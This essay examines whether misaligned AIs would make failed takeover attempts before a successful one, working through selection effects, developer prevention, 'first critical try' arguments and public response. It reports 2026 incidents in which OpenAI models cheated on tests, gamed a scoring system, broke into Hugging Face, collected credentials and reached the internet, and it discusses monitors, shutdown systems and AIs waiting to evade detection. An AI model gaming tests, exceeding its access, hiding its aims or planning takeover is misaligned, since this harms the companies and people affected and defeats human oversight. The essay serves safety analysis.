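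Another researcher replied that there could still be a dangerous gap between the level of ability at which misaligned AIs can reliably hide their aims and a much higher level at which a takeover becomes possible. In that case, AIs between the two levels would wait, and people would catch only AIs below the lower level, which might differ in important ways from those that hide successfully.

This reply assumes that the misaligned AIs are roughly allied, so that one would accept a later one winning instead. The gap is therefore most plausible for a series of similar models from one company and least plausible for a mix of rival AIs.

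Another participant in the debate about warning shots gave a 90% chance that an AI would do something comparable to a crime, such as embezzling money, and a 60% chance that one would do major damage, such as secretly planning to blow up a building and doing it. The participant gave only a 20% chance to a failed attempt to take over the world. These estimates assume that capabilities do not jump suddenly, that AIs able to do the damage in question are already doing a lot of work, and that people have not yet solved the problem in practice.

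These are one person's guesses from the time of GPT-3, and the 20% largely reflected how hard the future is to predict. It also excludes attempts that other AIs defeat, because the participant thought people would already have lost meaningful control by then. But the gap between 60% and 20% illustrates how someone can be fairly confident that misaligned AIs will cause visible harm and still doubt that any of them will try to take over and fail.

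### When developers stop the weak attempts

The argument so far assumes that any AI that wants to attempt a takeover is free to try. But developers work to prevent such attempts, and a reply to the reader's question under *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that prevention could undo the selection effect.

The reply compares developers to bidders who try not to overbid. Developers try moderately hard to prevent disaster, and may succeed for some time, though not indefinitely. Meanwhile, AI becomes more capable, and developers become less able to detect an AI's plans and keep it from attempting a takeover. The better they are at preventing attempts, and the more slowly that ability declines, the more capable the AI will be when one finally evades them. By then it may be far more capable than it needs to be to succeed.

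When every AI is free to act, the first to attempt a takeover tends to be the one that most overestimates itself. But when developers stop most AIs from trying, the first attempt tends to come from one they could not stop, which is more likely to be strong. This is the most serious objection to the prediction of early failure because it holds even if many AIs are badly overconfident.

The following example uses invented numbers. Three AIs appear one after another, and each will make one takeover attempt if it estimates its chance of success at above 50% and developers do not stop it.

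| AI, in order of appearance | Its own estimate | True chance of success | Chance that developers stop it from trying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 60% | 5% | 95% |
| Middling | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Strong | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Without prevention, the weak AI goes first and fails 95% of the time. With prevention, the weak AI makes the first attempt only 5% of the time, the middling one 19% and the strong one 61%. In the remaining 15%, none of them tries. If there is an attempt, the first one has a 64% chance of success, compared with 5% without prevention.

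Prevention still lowers the total risk of a takeover if failed attempts change nothing. In the example, the total chance is 87% without prevention and 66% with it, because prevention removes some attempts by the strong AI as well as most attempts by the weak one. It could increase the total risk only if what people would have learned from the early failures would have reduced the risk by more than prevention does.

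The reversal also depends on when developers stop an AI. The objection applies if they keep it from ever trying to take over, for example by training away its wish to do so, because then nobody sees a failed attempt. Defences that defeat an attempt already under way make an early failure more likely, since an attempt that developers catch is a failed attempt.

The objection is also less convincing if there are many weak AIs. If there were 100, and developers had an independent 95% chance of stopping each, the chance that at least one would get through is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. To reduce that to about 10%, developers would have to stop each one 99.9% of the time. But if the 100 AIs are copies of one model and the same measure stops them all, they have far fewer than 100 independent chances to get through. Prevention and optimism have opposite effects on the first attempt, and which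 effect is larger depends on how many independent chances the weak AIs get.

Prevention would also have to fail mainly against strong AIs. If it fails because someone sets it up wrong, a weak AI can benefit as easily as a strong one. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models is some evidence that developers can't yet stop everything weaker systems do, though it was not a takeover attempt.

The reply adds that AIs that can plan strategically will wait even longer if they are likely to be caught. That would make a late and capable first attempt more likely, except from AIs that expect to be discovered soon anyway.

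### The first critical try

Whether failed takeover attempts come before a successful one also matters for an argument about alignment, the task of making an AI's aims match what people intend. Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because they can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems but not with an AI powerful enough that misalignment would kill everyone.

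*On first critical tries in AI alignment*, by Carlsmith, analyses this idea, focusing on the first AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if it tried. From that point, people's safety depends on what the AI chooses to do, because nothing else would stop it. People might not know they had reached this point. Success with the first such AI would not be enough, because people might then build an even more powerful one.

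Critics reply that people will have aligned, or failed to align, many general AI systems before any of them is more powerful than humanity. They think "last try" is a better name for the critical attempt. The dispute is partly about what to count, since the critics count every attempt at alignment and Yudkowsky counts only those where failure is fatal, which people can fail only once. The main disagreement is about how much the earlier attempts teach people about the critical one.

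The word "critical" also suggests a sharper boundary than there may be. In a note, Carlsmith points out that an attempt succeeds with some probability, so there may instead be a succession of AIs, each more likely to succeed than the last. Suppose that four generations have chances of 5%, 20%, 50% and 80%. The first generation is too weak to be the critical one in the usual sense, but an attempt by it would still have a 5% chance of succeeding, so even a premature attempt is not entirely safe practice for people.

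Carlsmith thinks people can learn from failures that are not fatal, including by catching AIs that attempt a takeover. He also notes that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by first practising in less dangerous conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. The worry about AI is that no safe conditions may be similar enough. As Carlsmith explains in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, nobody can safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over in order to see whether it would.

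An overconfident AI might come close to providing this missing test. Good behaviour from an AI that knows it would lose is weak evidence of what it would do if it could win. But an AI that wrongly believes it can win faces the same choice, from its own point of view, as one that can. If it attempts a takeover, people learn that its aims were bad enough to make it try when it thought the odds were good. If it does not try, that is evidence in its favour, though people would need to know that it believed it could win.

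Such a failure would still give people only limited practice. It would reveal the aims of one AI, and a later AI might have different ones. It would not show that a remedy works on an AI strong enough to win, because people could test the remedy only on AIs they could still control. Developers might even fix the wrong fault by improving the AI's judgement of its chances without changing its aims. The AI would then still aim to take over but would be better at judging when to wait.

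Needing a critical try to go well also does not mean that disaster is the default. Carlsmith gives the example of deploying an AI that seems aligned but might be faking it. Training may not produce such deception, in which case the AI is safe even if no one has worked out how to prevent it. The people deploying it would still be taking a serious risk, because they would not know this beforehand.

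### How an early failure could be missing

McCluskey's argument excludes a sudden jump in capability. The example of 100 AIs that wait until they estimate an 80% chance of success helps show how large a jump would make an early failure unlikely. In that example, the most optimistic AI acts as soon as the true chance reaches 25%. If capability rises in steps instead of smoothly, the true chance will usually already be above 25% when that AI first decides to act, by half a step on average.

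| Size of each step, in log-odds | What a step does to the odds | Typical true chance at the first attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | Hardly changes them | 25% |
| 1 | Multiplies them by 2.7 | 35% |
| 2 | Multiplies them by 7.4 | 47% |
| 4 | Multiplies them by 55 | 71% |

With the largest steps, the first attempt will probably succeed, but it is typically still premature, because its 71% chance of success is below the AI's threshold of 80%. Early failure therefore becomes gradually less likely as progress becomes less smooth, and the selection effect doesn't disappear at any particular speed.

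If a single AI were far ahead of all others, most of the selection effect would disappear, because there would be no group whose most optimistic member could act first. If that AI's error had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, and it waited until it estimated an 80% chance of success, its attempt would fail about one time in four, compared with about three in four for 100 AIs. It would also have no rivals to hurry it. It might still fail if it was overconfident in general, or if it had many copies that could each act alone. Even without a sudden jump or a single leader, a well-prepared AI can sometimes be the first to act, as in titotal's 50-year simulation.

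A takeover might also need several AIs to coordinate, a case Carlsmith distinguishes from one in which a single AI could take over alone. If a takeover needs 50 AIs and an overconfident one starts without the others, its chance of success is close to zero, so needing to coordinate can make an early failure more likely. But very similar AIs might all act at once or not at all. One participant in the debate about warning shots expects this to make failure less likely, because a coordinated move is harder to get wrong.

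People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it from them. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* describes companies' plans to have AIs do more and more of the work of designing their successors, which would leave people with fewer of the key decisions. Manheim argues that no particular AI has to gain the control that people lose. If people gradually hand over decisions and can't take them back, no one has attempted a takeover, so there is no overconfident first attempt that could fail.

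Many AIs might instead each seize a little power for their own reasons, without a common plan. Carlsmith thinks the timing would then matter a great deal. If two AIs act six months apart, people may have dealt with the first and recovered full control before the second begins. If they act within a few days of each other, the first may still be causing trouble when the second starts, and people may not have time to learn from it.

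## What a failed attempt would change

A takeover attempt can fail and still be a disaster for people. McCluskey's post on Bayesian Investor lists four possible outcomes of a failed attempt. The mildest is a "fire alarm", an event that makes it socially acceptable to treat AI as an emergency. The second sets progress back by a century. In the third, so many people die that another primate species builds the next AGI, and in the fourth, Earth becomes lifeless.

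The AI loses in all four cases, either because people shut it down or because it can't maintain the technology it runs on. An AGI that wrongly thinks it can do without human workers might kill most of them and then stop working when the power stations do, so its failure wouldn't save anyone.

An attempt can fail and still do damage from which people never recover, so the chance that it fails is higher than the chance that people recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt has a 25% chance of succeeding, a 15% chance of failing after doing such damage, and a 60% chance of failing with limited damage. The chance of failure is then 75%, but the chance that people recover is only 60%. titotal, who doubts that an AI able to kill everyone is coming soon, still warns fellow sceptics that many would-be conquerors killed a great many people before they failed.

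### Four steps from failure to safety

A failed attempt that people survive makes them safer only if they notice it and recognise that the AI acted deliberately, and if people with the power to act then believe this and respond with measures that reduce later risk. The table gives an invented probability for each of these four steps, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
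| --- | --- | --- |
| People notice the attempt | 80% | 80% |
| They recognise it as deliberate | 60% | 48% |
| People with power believe them | 50% | 24% |
| The response reduces later risk | 40% | 10% |

None of the steps is very unlikely, but the chance of completing all four is only 9.6%. Each step would need a probability of about 84% to bring the overall chance to 50%.

The chance of a good response may be too low for an early failed attempt to reduce the overall risk. In an earlier example, a patient AI has an 80% chance of taking over, and a careless AI with a 20% chance tries first. If the careless AI fails and people respond well, the patient AI's chance falls to 40%. With a 9.6% chance of a good response, the total chance of a takeover is about 81%, slightly higher than without the careless AI. The early attempt lowers the total only if the chance of a good response is above 12.5%,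 not counting any harm the attempt does.

Repeated failures would give people more chances to respond, but how much this helps depends on why they failed to respond the first time. If each failure had an independent 9.6% chance of leading to a good response, ten failures would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Suppose instead that there is a 12% chance that governments can respond well at all, and that if they can, each failure has an 80% chance of prompting a good response. The first failure still has a 9.6% chance of leading to a good response, but ten failures have only a 12% chance of producing at least one.

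Much of the disagreement about warning shots is about which of these cases is closer to the truth. titotal finds it absurd that people would survive several attempts to conquer the world and carry on as usual, and expects public support for drastic safety measures to rise sharply. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think a warning will help only if people have prepared for it, and that so far they have not. On the book's website, they call it a fantasy that a large enough shock would bring the world to its senses.

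No one has seen a failed takeover attempt, so the best evidence about these steps comes from lesser incidents. OpenAI disclosed several in 2026, and none was shown to be a takeover attempt. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to cheat on a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found the models had worked for days to get a scoring system to accept their cheating.

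### Noticing

OpenAI says one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was communicating and reaching the internet in ways it was not supposed to. The people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was. They fixed what they took to be the problem, and testing resumed. Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own models until July 20, about eight weeks after the first signs.

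Someone at OpenAI had therefore noticed the behaviour long before the company as a whole understood it. A failed takeover attempt could go unrecognised in the same way if one engineer saw something odd and fixed it without telling the people who could have worked out what it meant.

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but not during these tests. When it later ran its current monitoring system on the records, it concluded that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

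Detection was much faster in the next major incident. On September 20, a model in training reached the internet when it should have had no access. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes. But the system that should then have automatically shut down the training run failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

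Neither incident tests how well people would notice an AI that was trying hard to hide a failure. An AI that abandoned its plan halfway might leave few traces. People would then mostly see the failures that went furthest or were clumsiest, and might misjudge how often AIs try.

### Telling what happened

Even after people notice an attack, they may not know who or what is behind it. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face did not know at first who had broken into its systems. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

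Once people know that an AI did it, they have to work out why. The agents in July collected passwords and other credentials because they wanted answers to a test, but an AI at an early stage of a takeover attempt might collect the same things. OpenAI could tell which it was partly because it had records of the agents' reasoning. If an AI left no such record, or a misleading one, people might mistake a takeover attempt for another case of cheating.

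A standard scale of seriousness could make such judgements easier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control). Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 4 includes measurable harm and strategic concealment. The July incident is hard to place because it began in a controlled test and ended with a break-in at another company. A takeover attempt that began in a laboratory would be hard to place for the same reason, and people who wanted to play it down could point to where it started.

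But people might respond strongly even if they never settle whether an AI acted deliberately. titotal imagines a faulty AI killing several babies in a hospital nursery, and doubts that the public would care whether the company called it a glitch or a rebellion. A response could then follow without the second step, so multiplying the four probabilities would understate how likely a response is. But it might address the wrong problem, for example by requiring stricter product testing when the real problem was that the AI wanted power.

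### Being believed

Researchers who favour an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI have listed conditions that a warning shot must meet to lead to effective action. It has to happen early enough for people to act, and it has to make a strong impression on them. It should be sudden, so that people don't gradually get used to the danger, and it has to surprise them. People must also see AI as the cause and respond by opposing further AI development rather than wanting more of it. Finally, a suitable policy has to be ready.

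The researchers applied most of these conditions to pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks, and concluded that quite plausibly no warning shot will produce an adequate response. They did not assess a rogue AI. A failed takeover attempt would probably be more surprising than another cyberattack, and once people recognised it as deliberate, they would find it hard to blame anything but AI. Whether it made a strong impression would depend on how far it got.

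Earlier cyberattacks suggest that people pay more attention to disruption of their daily lives than to an attack's technical seriousness. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. An AI that came close to taking over a data centre could be far more dangerous than either attack and still get less attention than a petrol shortage.

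The July incident got little attention in some places. A campaigner in France complained that the press there had mostly ignored it and covered a planned ban on social media for under-15s instead. Officials may also lack the background to see why such an event matters. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis, and found a real gap in people's understanding of what losing control of AI could lead to.

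People can also get used to incidents. The day before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, it described another case, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Six more incidents followed in mid-September (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026), and the training incident of September 20 came days later. That makes at least nine in about ten weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares expect each slightly more competent escape attempt to seem like old news, until one succeeds.

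A clumsy attempt might even make people feel safer. Discussing the selection argument, titotal worries that the AI worst at judging its chances may also be laughably bad at the attack, and that people may then conclude AI is no threat. titotal thinks this would matter only if there were few rogue AIs, because with many, a series of stronger and stronger attacks would soon correct the mistake.

The complacent conclusion would rest on its own selection error, because people can learn little from the first AI to act about the AIs that have chosen to wait, some of which may be much stronger. In the earlier example of 100 AIs that differ in ability, the most able AI is usually still waiting when the first mover acts, so anyone who judged the danger by the first mover would underestimate it. titotal's reply is also less reassuring if AIs improve quickly, since the second or third attack might then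 be strong enough to succeed.

The opposite danger is that people will hear too many warnings. If researchers exaggerate weak evidence to prompt action, others may stop listening to them before a real attempt occurs. Some people who work on AI safety already worry that the field can make only so many alarming claims before it loses credibility.

### What kind of response

Both sides of the debate cite the attacks of September 11, 2001. For titotal, they show how strongly people react to a frightening new threat, because about 3,000 deaths led to two decades of passengers taking off their shoes at airports. Chernobyl similarly helped hold back nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the If Anyone Builds It site that the United States also responded to September 11 by overthrowing Iraq's government, which was largely unrelated to the attacks.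 Some officials already wanted to do this and used the attacks as an excuse.

These examples are compatible because a shock can produce a huge response, but the form of that response depends on which plans already have support. Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government were already prepared to push for one.

Yudkowsky and Soares give COVID as an example of a wasted warning. Experts had long worried that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic, and they still disagree about whether one started this pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that one did should have been enough to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but such research continued with few restrictions as of August 2025. They expect some people to draw equally convenient lessons from an AI disaster. If a terrorist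 used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might argue that they needed to build a better AI quickly to defend against the next one.

The July break-in prompted a mild version of this argument. When Hugging Face tried to use a leading American model for its defence, the model's safety restrictions interfered, so the company used an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that every defender should have broad access to AI. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the incident to support stronger security standards and giving advanced AI to cyber defenders. Such measures could make a takeover harder, because a misaligned AI would find fewer weaknesses to exploit. But they mainly address computer security and would do little about an AI's reasons for wanting control.

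Even when people want to fix the right problem, they may not know how. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes to details such as a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, and changed the design. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies can't learn from failures this way because nobody understands a model's workings well enough to trace a failure to such a specific cause. Instead, the companies retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

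The July investigation is a partial counterexample. OpenAI identified several patterns behind the agents' behaviour, including cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. It also found that cheating had become more common during training, which had rewarded it. This is more than a decision to retrain the model and hope for the best. But OpenAI described what the model tended to do and how the tendency grew, and did not find a cause inside the model comparable to the wire NASA found.

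### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its own development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision partly to the Hugging Face incident and partly to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was shifting resources towards safety. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

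OpenAI also now expects its staff to pause an activity if a monitor raises a serious alarm about it and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before July, there was no such clear rule, and an early warning had led to no action.

The September incident happened less than five weeks after the August announcement. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its safety argument had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped the training run and then, from September 20 to October 1, paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools.

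OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes what changed afterwards. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look continually for weaknesses in their own containment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

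The 35 seconds is far shorter than the two and a half hours the model kept running in September, but that count starts only at the order to halt. In July, most of the delay came before anyone understood there was something to stop.

OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to have such documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning, though it acknowledges that the arguments are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Because OpenAI had written down its assumptions, it could identify which one failed in the September incident, but only after a model had broken it.

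Measured against the four steps, the 2026 response was better than pessimists might have predicted. OpenAI had a great deal to lose, yet it twice stopped some of its most valuable work, although no one had died and the models had not been trying to take over. But the response was narrow, because one company decided when to stop and when to resume, and OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. In September, OpenAI said it would advocate international agreement on when and how development should slow or stop, but that promise does not bind its competitors.

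These measures make a model less likely to get out of a test environment by accident or in pursuit of a high score, but it is harder to say how much they reduce the risk of a takeover. An AI that wanted control and was good at judging its chances might wait until its developers released it.

### A response that comes too late

A drastic response can also fail. In an exercise in Washington, DC, based on the *AI 2027* scenario, the players included well-known AI experts and former government officials. An AI went rogue so conspicuously that the players got about the clearest warning they could have hoped for. They shut AI down internationally by unplugging the servers, but this took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers around the world, and the players had switched off the other AIs that might have helped to fight it. At the end, the players largely agreed that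 they had lost.

A game's outcome reflects what its designers and players believe about AI, so it can't establish that a hidden AI would win. One reason to doubt that it would is that the most capable models need a lot of expensive hardware, so a rogue AI on a few stolen computers would have to compete for computing power with companies and governments running stronger models. This protection weakens as models become cheaper to run, and it would be weaker still if people had turned all the other AIs off. But the exercise does illustrate that the AI behind a failed attempt may survive it, a possibility the four steps leave out.

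Even a good response may reduce the risk only for a limited time. In the example of the careless and patient AIs, better defences cut the patient AI's chance from 80% to 40%, a fall of about 1.8 in log-odds. If AI gains 1 in log-odds a year, the patient AI will be back at 80% in less than two years. If it gains 1 a month, that will take less than two months. People therefore need to keep improving defences, or also slow the growth of AI's capabilities. The risk could rise sooner if one failed attempt prompts other AIs to act before people find them.

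In titotal's story about the secret biological factory, the first response doesn't last either. Governments hold summits and pass regulations, and developers promise that their newest designs will not rebel. After a few quiet years, people begin to trust AI again. The major military powers ban nearly all AI development only after another AI releases a virus that kills several thousand people. So even an optimist about warning shots imagines that thousands might die before the response is adequate.

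### Planning for a warning

People who want to plan for warning shots argue that uncertainty about the response is a reason to prepare, because a modest amount of work beforehand might decide whether the response is good or bad. Governments find it hard to justify strict rules against a danger nobody has seen, but after an incident they would be responding to a real harm rather than trying to prevent a hypothetical one. Deciding in advance what would count as a serious attempt, and what should follow, would also make it harder for people to explain the event away.

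A prepared plan would mostly affect the last of the four steps in the table. If it raised the chance of an effective response from 40% to 80%, the chance of completing all four steps would double to about 19%. The careless AI's attempt reduces the total chance of a takeover when this figure is above 12.5%, but here the reduction would be small, from 80% if the careless AI had never existed to 78%.

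Planning for a warning shot has risks too. People who expect one to help their cause may be tempted to exaggerate an incident, or even provoke one, and they may put off measures they could take now. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to prepare for warnings but not wait for them, because a clear one may never come. titotal, who is much more confident that warnings will come, also wants people to start early, by monitoring for premature attempts and building defences against AIs weak enough to beat.
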